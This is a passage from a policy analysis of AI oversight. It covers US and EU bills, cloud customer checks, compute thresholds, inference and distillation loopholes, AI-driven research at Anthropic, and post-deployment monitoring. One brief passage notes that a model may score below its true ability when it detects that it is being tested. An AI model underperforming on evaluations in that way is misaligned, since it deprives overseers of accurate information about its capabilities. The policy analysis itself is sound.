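SAFE also goes furthest on internal deployment, because the government would test models before internal use as well as before release. MONITOR's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies at release. The July version of FRONTIER fell between the two. It would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered a developer to suspend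 a model used only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision also adds disclosure and audit rules for cases where AI does much of the work of developing its successors and people do little of it, known as recursive self-improvement.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a law can miss internal models. Its sponsors introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face breach, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the bill would probably not have applied to it. The Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

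The bills also differ in what officials would receive. Under the July FRONTIER text, every frontier developer would have published a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, and sent reports of critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. None of these items is a compute figure. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would require more information about development. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

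The NSA would have 30 days to complete its review, with a possible 30-day extension, but a developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a similar provision in a proposal for mandatory CAISI testing, because an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let models be released before testing was finished. But a deadline also protects developers from an agency that never decides. Congress would have to fund the testers well enough to finish on time to avoid choosing between incomplete testing and indefinite delay.

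SAFE comes closest to making compute part of the inspection. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision under which CAISI could hold companies to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on it without knowing how much a company had used. But the limit would bind the developer, and the comparison mentions no duty on cloud platforms or chip suppliers in any of the three bills. Evaluators inside a company would therefore see the compute it recorded there but could miss what it rented elsewhere under another name.

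SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not have to be in place until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If OpenAI's pilots started when it announced them, Transluce's six-week pilot will end around the new year and Apollo's four-month pilot will end in March. No law would then require OpenAI to invite either of them back.

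## The view that authorities should collect less

Developers' reports, customer checks, chip registers and evaluators inside companies all give more people access to private information. Critics think an authority should first name a decision it has to make, then ask only for the facts that could change that decision, and only from the companies concerned. Collecting more than that adds costs and a risk of leaks, and makes nobody safer unless an official acts on the extra information.

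Much of the case for collecting less comes from comments sent to the Commerce Department in April 2024 about its proposed rule on foreign cloud customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small and medium-sized internet companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a lobby group whose members include major cloud providers, wanted platforms to look for abuse instead of collecting identities. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer group, objected to the risk of privacy breaches.

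Some supporters of this view are in government. The president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' use of American infrastructure. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. President Trump's order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing.

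Civil-liberties lawyers share some of these worries without wanting weaker oversight. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warns that treating model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and executive discretion over privacy and civil rights. He also thinks letting companies police themselves weakens independent checks.

### Lawful customers and foreign clouds

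Platforms would have had to question every customer to find the foreign ones, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said the department should not "require everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet". It argued that the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include blog hosts and online storage. Platforms would also have had to keep identity records on people who had done nothing suspicious. CCIA feared that some foreign governments would demand these records, or copy the rule to find dissidents and journalists.

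Lawful customers might then move to foreign suppliers. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) warned that other countries could respond by requiring data to stay within their borders, which would help American companies' competitors. Criminals might stay, since they can use stolen identities. The presidential committee expected the market in stolen identities to grow to meet their demand.

A high threshold resolves most of this objection. A hacker can rent a server for an hour with a stolen card, but the Irish company in the earlier example needed 20,000 chips for five months, at a cost of about $140 million. No platform takes an order of that size without knowing who will pay. The committee was considering hackers who use ordinary servers, so its conclusion has little bearing on customers like this one.

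The EU, California and BIS's November rule already use thresholds, but a duty to report all cloud customers at frontier scale is only a proposal. The November rule also covers American chips in foreign data centres, so moving abroad would help a customer less than it would have in 2024, unless it chose a platform that runs on Chinese chips.

The technology newsletter Interconnected objects that who some customers are matters more than how much computing power they use, because officials would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny job. Platforms could compare customers' names with government blacklists and report only the matches. This would expose few lawful users but, as Interconnected acknowledges, it would miss blacklisted organisations that rent through shell companies.

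CCIA instead proposed a programme in which platforms detect and respond to abuse of their services. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology saw potential in this if the department set minimum requirements and gave platforms due process before withdrawing their exemption from identity checks. Such a programme could catch an attack launched from a rented server, but it would be unlikely to reveal a training run, which looks like ordinary business until someone misuses the finished model. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended going ahead with only customer identification for now, and asked the department to explain more clearly what it meant to achieve by monitoring AI.

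### A file worth stealing

According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the department wanted platforms to report the expected computing power of a foreign customer's training run, its start and completion dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. A spy who obtained this information would know when the weights would be ready to steal and which defences had failed before. A competitor would learn roughly when to expect a rival's next model. French AI experts raised the danger to trade secrets in a report to President Macron.

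An authority can avoid building such a file by leaving the records with the company and inspecting them only when it has cause. The EU already treats technical documentation this way, as BIS does most customer checks under the November rule. The drawback is that officials need a reason to ask, but a short notice giving only the developer's name, the planned FLOP and the dates would supply one. Such a notice would be much less useful to a thief than a description of the company's defences.

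Totals can replace named records for some purposes. The EU's energy reports from data centres, for example, don't identify tenants. But totals hide little when they cover very few companies. If an authority published the combined training compute of two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Statistical offices withhold such totals for this reason. There are about five frontier companies, so totals would protect a cloud platform's thousands of customers much better than they would protect the frontier companies.

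Cryptography could let officials check a figure without seeing the records behind it. Suppose the Irish company splits its run between three platforms, which bill it for x₁, x₂ and x₃ chip-hours. Each platform picks a secret random number r and publishes a commitment, C = gˣ × hʳ. Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. The random number hides x, and the platform can't later claim a different x.

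When officials multiply the three commitments, the exponents add. The product is g raised to the power x₁ + x₂ + x₃, times h raised to the power r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The company gives officials these two sums, and they check that the sums reproduce the product. They learn that the company used a total of about 70 million chip-hours, but not how it divided its business. With an additional proof, the company could show that its total was below a legal threshold without revealing the total.

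Some cryptocurrencies use this method to hide the size of payments, but its use in AI oversight is only a proposal. It would solve the problem that no single platform can see a customer's total, but it wouldn't show whether the platforms had entered their figures honestly or whether the customer had also rented from a fourth platform.

### Turning information against a company

A government that knows which platform a developer depends on and when its next training run will end can use that information to pressure the developer. The US government pressured Anthropic twice in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and the Commerce Department used export law to shut down two of the company's models. Allison and Triolo add that foreign governments may distrust a system in which the US government can order a platform to cut off a customer without explaining how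 it decided.

Recent changes at CAISI have made this worry more serious. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, so misuse could also help a company. Others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

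One remedy is to separate the body that collects information from the one that punishes. American pilots have sent confidential reports of safety problems to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The law likewise bars the US Census Bureau from passing a company's answers to tax inspectors or prosecutors.

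Only some AI oversight bodies have this separation. CAISI and UK AISI test models but can't fine anyone, whereas the European Commission and BIS both collect information and impose penalties. CAISI's separation protects companies less if its staff answer to the White House, which decides which models to stop.

The EU's confidentiality rule and section 705 of the Defense Production Act already limit how authorities can reuse the information they collect. But the president can lift the American limit, so it protects a company least when that company is in a dispute with the president.

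Collecting less wouldn't remove the danger either, since the government suspended Anthropic's models at a time when no federal law required regular reports on compute. A short statutory list of what a company must supply would at least give the company grounds to refuse other requests.

### Costs for companies that pose little risk

The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that checking one cloud customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which each review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. For a web host whose customer pays $10 a month, even the department's estimate equals nearly four months of revenue from that customer. CCIA warned that some platforms would stop offering free security services that small businesses and charities rely on, such as protection against floods of malicious traffic.

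For a frontier customer like the Irish company, the same $4,500 review would add about 0.003 per cent to a bill of $140 million. Delay would matter more, since a 210-day review would take longer than the 145-day training run. A platform could reduce the delay by checking large customers once and updating their files before each new order.

Interconnected also expects the burden to fall on companies that can bear it. There are a handful of large cloud platforms, and most already meet strict compliance rules because they serve banks. If they do the checking, AI start-ups don't have to. The newsletter concedes that this would strengthen the largest platforms against new competitors, and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea.

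A threshold saves work only if companies can tell who is above it without investigating everyone. Under BIS's November rule, a data centre needs to know which customers have owners in restricted countries before it can add up their chips. The threshold of 750 H100s therefore reduces the number of customers who need a licence much more than the number the data centre must check. It would be better for data centres to start with each customer's chip count, which is already on the bill, and check ownership only above a certain count.

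### More reports than officials can use

A broad reporting duty can produce far more reports than investigators follow up, as has happened in banking. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a survey of 19 large American banks, published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for such banks, those that kept track said investigators had followed up a median of 4 per cent of their reports.

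Investigators may have used some of the other 96 per cent. They can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the survey couldn't count every use. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency have said that the main suspect appears in some kind of bank filing in more than four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that prove useful.

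Banks file so many reports partly because they can be penalized heavily for missing a suspicious customer but are seldom penalized for reporting an innocent one. Cloud platforms would probably also report when in doubt if the law required them to report "suspicious" training. A reporting duty based on a fixed amount of compute would leave them less room to report out of caution.

AI oversight bodies have far fewer people than the agencies that search bank reports. In the table, the EU AI Office's staff figures come from Soares, CAISI's budget request from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), and BIS's budget figures from Torres Trade Law. GAO, the congressional watchdog, counted BIS's funded positions. UK AISI's budget is inferred from AP's statement that CAISI's budget is about an eighth as large.

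| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Increase sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145, with 38 on AI safety | Part of the Commission's budget | 38 more staff |
| CAISI | A small team without a permanent head | $10 million to $11 million | To $28 million in 2027 |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, by its own count | About $80 million | – |
| BIS | 585 funded positions in 2024 | $235 million in 2026 | To $450 million and 1,077 positions in 2027 |

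Other counts of the AI Office's safety unit range from 36 people, in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), to just over 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the 38 extra staff as an expansion already under way, while Soares reported that they depended on the 2027 budget. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

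CAISI's position is worse. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Even the requested $28 million would be about a third of what Britain spends.

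BIS has much more money but a far larger workload. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that BIS's export administration division has 218 employees and receives more than 30,000 licence applications a year. Even if every employee handled licences, each would have to process about one application every two working days. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) cites an August survey by the US-China Business Council in which 95 per cent of 31 companies said their licences were delayed. Some cases had waited more than a year, although BIS's limit is 90 days. One current and two former employees said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application.

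The November rule will add to the queue. Data centres already serving restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so even an operator that applied on the first day would need BIS to meet its own deadline for decisions.

More money may not shorten the licence backlog. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, BIS wants 290 new special agents and more than 65 export control officers abroad, up from 25, but doesn't mention the backlog. Congress also may not approve the request. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) and got $235 million.

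Staff shortages don't explain every failure to act. Former Commerce officials, speaking anonymously, told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at places in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors did nothing. If they are right, BIS already had the information it needed, and a new reporting duty wouldn't have helped.

Limited capacity is a strong reason not to send thousands of customer files to BIS or CAISI, but a much weaker reason not to keep a register of frontier training runs. If five developers each started one large run a month, officials would receive 60 notices a year. The AI Office's safety unit could read that many, although testing the resulting models would take far more work. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI made a similar point to Soares, saying regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable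 models.

### Sharing between agencies and countries

Companies would have to report less often if agencies could share what they receive, but the rules that protect companies' secrets restrict sharing. American officials can face prosecution for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority. Export licence files are confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that release is in the national interest, though congressional committees can request them. CAISI has little access to the FTC's files. A law on compute reports would have to specify which agencies may receive them and for what purpose.

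Agencies in Brussels can also have different access to the same model. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency while the AI Office was still struggling to get it. The cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but a developer that gives one agency access could limit what that agency passes on.

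Sharing information across borders is even harder. The AI Act lets the Commission give confidential information to a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that protects it adequately. EU privacy law also restricts sending personal data abroad. That law covers data about people, not companies, so an authority could send a developer's total FLOP abroad more easily than a customer file that names a company's owners.

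Many Europeans also distrust American access to their data. Allison and Triolo recall the backlash in France against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data held on servers abroad. They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected facts under agreed rules. American cloud platforms would confirm that a foreign customer had notified its government, without routinely sending the US government details of the run.

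No such agreement exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, is working on common testing methods and documentation standards, according to Lawfare. Common documentation standards would make reports easier to compare, but they wouldn't give anyone the right to see those reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, while the United States opposes international regulation. Allison and Triolo expect China to be the hardest country to include, though they think it is more likely to accept a multilateral system than one designed in Washington.

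## Whether compute figures still show where the risk is

A high compute threshold removes much of the burden that critics object to, because small companies and ordinary customers fall below it. But the threshold works only if the dangerous models are above it. Cloud reporting and chip registers depend on the same assumption, since computing power is nearly all they measure. If a company can build a dangerous model with a modest cluster, officials could miss that model even with perfect records of every large cluster.

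### Compute as a first filter

Officials can learn a model's planned compute before the model can be tested, and can check the figure against chips and cloud bills. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives some recent support for that last point. Pachocki describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to pre-train a model on a huge amount of data, and then drawing out the model's abilities. He attributes the sharp improvement in OpenAI's pre-training in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

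A bigger training run may also explain the leap in ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis, considers the possibility that the model was simply larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again as compute returns to its trend. The author found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so outsiders can't check this.

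Hardly anyone defends compute as the only test. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the literature and concludes that thresholds help identify potentially highly capable models but can't replace later checks. Ansari cites Hooker, a prominent critic, who argues that the link between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Erben and colleagues, who offer the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold, concede that their framework covers only training. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many dangerous models a compute filter misses, and how quickly that number is growing.

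### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years. An ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years if the yearly fall is threefold, or after about 1.3 years if it is sixfold.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their estimates of the halving time ranged from 5 months (a 5.3-fold fall each year) to 14 months (1.8-fold).

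Their data ended in 2023, and progress has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of task that models can complete, argues that companies made this extra progress in 2024 and 2025 without increasing their spending on compute any faster than before. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

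At Anthropic, at least, the opposite happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week investigation using the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, its main finding is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was not because training compute had started to grow faster.

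A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which together had the effect of twelve times as much compute each year. If progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast while compute still grows fourfold, everything else has to improve by a factor of 12^1.9 ÷ 4, or about 28, each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about eight months. This assumes that index scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, and it counts every gain that didn't come from training compute as greater efficiency. It also extends one company's results to the whole industry, so it suggests that old estimates may be out of date but is too uncertain to replace them.

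Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot calculate a better rate. Published estimates therefore vary widely, and the true figure may be higher than any of them.

### Compute that a training threshold misses

A model can also become more capable after training if it does more computation for each answer. Many models use only some of their weights, or parameters, on any one token, and the weights in use are called active. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing T tokens with N active weights takes about 2NT FLOP. Training on a token requires about three times as much computation, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights.

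By this formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10²⁶ FLOP to produce 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. That equals California's threshold for training runs, but there is no training run to report. In the autumn of 2026, software connected directly to Google's models was using almost 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens would take about 11 days. Ansari found no mention of inference in the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order or Britain's emerging code.

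The compute a model spends on one difficult task is a greater concern than its total inference compute, which could be large simply because a popular chatbot handles many harmless requests, such as requests for recipes. Suppose a model finds a working answer to a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In practice the chance is lower because attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, and someone still has to recognise the right answer. Recognising it is easy in hacking, where an attack either works or doesn't. Ansari gives the example of a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that matches one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning longer and trying repeatedly.

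Distillation saves compute in another way, by training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability without repeating its training. A threshold that counts only the small model's training compute will miss the large model's contribution, so officials would need to know which large model was used and how much compute it took to train.

California's law already counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning after pre-training, but this may add very little to the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute, so a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would usually stay below 1.01 × 10²⁶ in total. The largest reinforcement-learning runs now use much more than 1 per cent, but officials still couldn't tell from the total how much ability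 each stage had added.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pre-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. His evidence is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, were almost equally good at the prediction task that pre-training teaches. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times as much as GPT-4 and still below California's threshold.

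Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to find by looking for one large cluster, though it doesn't reduce the compute the model needs. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that large runs needed chips in one place, but simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggest that developers could exceed some proposed thresholds by using many smaller sites, at a cost that rises steeply for the largest runs. Oversight bodies can address this by adding up a developer's compute across all its sites and suppliers.

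### When models do the research

Much of the compute that training thresholds don't count is inference that developers run internally. Oversight bodies have a particular reason to ask about it, because a company whose models do much of its research may improve its next model faster than an observer would expect from its chip purchases.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and it works fully autonomously in none of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's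 most-used internal platform.

Thirty thousand agents may not use much compute by the standards of a frontier training run. If each writes 50 tokens a second using a model with 100 billion active parameters, together they use 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or just under 10²⁵ in a year. Agents also read a lot of text, which could multiply that total several times. Even at ten times the total, a year of their work would use about as much compute as one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An official looking only at the company's total compute could easily miss their work, so the number of agents and the kind of work they do are more informative.

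How a company divides its chips between research and serving customers would also help show where the risk is. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A company that gives scarce chips to its own researchers gives up sales, presumably because it expects the research to be worth more.

Anthropic disclosed part of this split. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12 per cent of the compute used for research done by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same figures as compute used for safety monitoring, a narrower category. Since two news reports can differ over what one company's figures cover, an authority comparing several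 companies will need to define the categories itself. Neither report gives the share of Anthropic's total inference used internally, the figure Charnock and colleagues wanted.

Anthropic measured all of this itself, from Slack messages and other work records. METR's later investigation provides a partial check. METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI, with the contribution growing over time, but it had to rely partly on employees' self-reports. Users of the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. Exaggeration may explain some of that gap, as may time spent waiting for experiments or other people.

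METR and Pachocki disagree about how much AI contributes, though they studied different companies and measured different things. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's pace of progress nearly doubled while its training compute kept growing at the same rate, so an official who saw only the compute figures would have missed the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

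Training notices would still have been useful. The Indian Express reports that the research gains came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Any that were large enough to require notice before training would have been on an official list while the public didn't know they existed.

### Which way to move the threshold

Article 51 of the *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

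The right threshold depends on what it is for. Suppose it was set correctly at the end of 2023, and that efficiency has since improved threefold a year. To catch the same abilities three years later, the Commission would have to lower it 27-fold, to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. To cover only the largest models of the day, the threshold would have to rise with frontier training compute. At the historical growth of three- to fourfold a year that *METR Time Horizons* cites, it would now be between about 3 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the lower figure.

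Political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and also giving companies a way to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

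In February 2026 the Commission listed the review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although officials need criteria other than compute for dangerous models below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. He expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months. In September, Ansari still listed the threshold as in force.

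Raising the threshold would save work for the AI Office, which has few staff, but it would do nothing about efficient models that are already below it. A possible compromise is to keep a low threshold for a one-page notice and reserve the expensive duties, such as outside testing, for models that are near the frontier or do well on a short capability test.

A threshold could adjust automatically, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. Officials would need a register of training runs to calculate it, and developers would need to know it before they start training. The Commission could publish the figure once a year.

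Experts proposing international agreements disagree widely about where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. These four would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the main run. Three also limit or regulate processing speed, starting in one case at 16 H100 chips. A speed limit has the advantage of covering inference as well as training, because it applies to the hardware regardless of its use. BIS's November rule on foreign data centres works in a similar way.

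### Counting inference or testing ability

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute into one score by adding their logarithms, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another would get the same score if it used ten times as much to answer. The paper describes this measure as imperfect. The right weights probably differ between tasks, since extra attempts help more with a mathematical proof than with recalling a fact. And after the developer has filed its report, users can still decide how long the model works on a problem.

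A developer could instead report the most inference its product allows for a single task and the average for internal agents. Officials could then test the model at that maximum, so they would know before release that it can reason for hours.

Capability tests are the most direct remedy because they measure what officials care about. But the results come too late to help schedule testers, and a model may score below its true ability if it detects that it is being tested. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason not to draw out its model's best performance in the tests.

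Pachocki proposes perplexity, a measure that depends less on the choice of task. It shows how well a pre-trained model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a lower figure is better. The probabilities in the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

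| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. This limit would still work as pre-training becomes more efficient, because a model at 0.70 would be treated the same even if it got there with half the compute. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by TheZvi, prefers this kind of limit to one based on compute.

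But perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. Pachocki concedes that it doesn't reflect gains from reasoning, which have been among the largest of recent years. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which competitors can't use to test their models, and scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. An authority could write its own secret test set and run every developer's model on it, but it would need access to the models before their later training.

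### Duties that attach to the company

A law could instead base a company's duties on its size or activities, and apply them to everything it develops. A developer that had spent a certain amount on AI research in a year, or had trained one frontier model, would have to report on all its significant models. Using distillation, extra inference or a new training method wouldn't take a model outside the rules. The duties would also cover research models that never go on sale, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

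A company-based duty suits internal research particularly well, because the number of agents at work and the share of research they lead are facts about a company, and officials can't sensibly assign either to one training run. It could require companies to report both every month, together with the share of inference they use internally.

Most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue cutoff, so the revenue test narrows the law's coverage. A rule that applied to companies above either one would cover a rich developer whose unusually efficient models stay below the compute threshold. It would also cover many large companies that do no advanced AI work, unless it counted spending on AI instead of revenue.

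Company-based duties are weakest against newcomers. A small company that distils a frontier model might spend too little to be covered. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that openly available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A compute threshold might miss the small company too, but a capability test could catch it. It makes sense to apply company-based duties to the handful of leading developers, use a training-compute threshold to find new ones, and test models that others report or that do unexpectedly well in public.

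### The missing measurements

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

To find out how well compute predicts risk, an authority would need the training compute of a few dozen recent models, divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning and the production of training data. It would then need to run the same dangerous-capability tests on every model, each at several fixed amounts of inference. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be working if nearly all the models that passed the tests were above it, but would miss too much to rely on alone if a fifth of them were below it. Repeating the tests on recent models every six months would show how quickly the result was changing,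 and so give a direct estimate of efficiency.

The AI Office could start now with the training-compute figures that many providers already have to document. But providers of open models without systemic risk don't have to document them, and the Act requires records of such safety tests only for models with systemic risk. The AI Office would therefore have to run most of the tests itself for models below the threshold, where the filter might be failing, and it might also have to estimate the compute used to train the open ones.

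## Whether use can be followed after a model is released

Training figures and capability tests describe a model before most people have used it. After release, the same model might sort job applications at a thousand companies and help one gang write fraudulent emails. Overseers can't distinguish between these uses by looking at the model's compute figure. Data & Society therefore wants oversight to cover the whole chain of development and deployment.

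*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request. Companies that run models could supply the number of users and the volume of inference, broken down by industry and region. Companies that build products on models could report what the products are for and how much they rely on tools such as a web browser, which indicates how far a model can act on its own. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts would give some idea of how often people try to misuse a model. An oversight body also needs to know which version runs where, because a fix to the newest version doesn't help customers who still use an older one.

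How many of these facts anyone can supply depends on how the model reaches its users.

| Fact | Developer's own service | Resale through a cloud platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Developer counts accounts and tokens | Platform counts business customers and tokens; each customer counts its own users | Host counts downloads |
| Sector and purpose | Developer can infer some of it from conversations | Mostly known only to the business customer | Known only to whoever runs the copy |
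| Tools the model can use | Developer knows its own tools and sees many others in requests | Visible in requests, which the platform may not keep | Known only to whoever runs the copy |
| Misuse | Developer can monitor for it | Platform can monitor for it, within its contracts | Often unknown until a victim notices |
| Version and location | Developer knows | Platform knows | Host knows what it offers, not which altered copies are running |

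### The developer's own service

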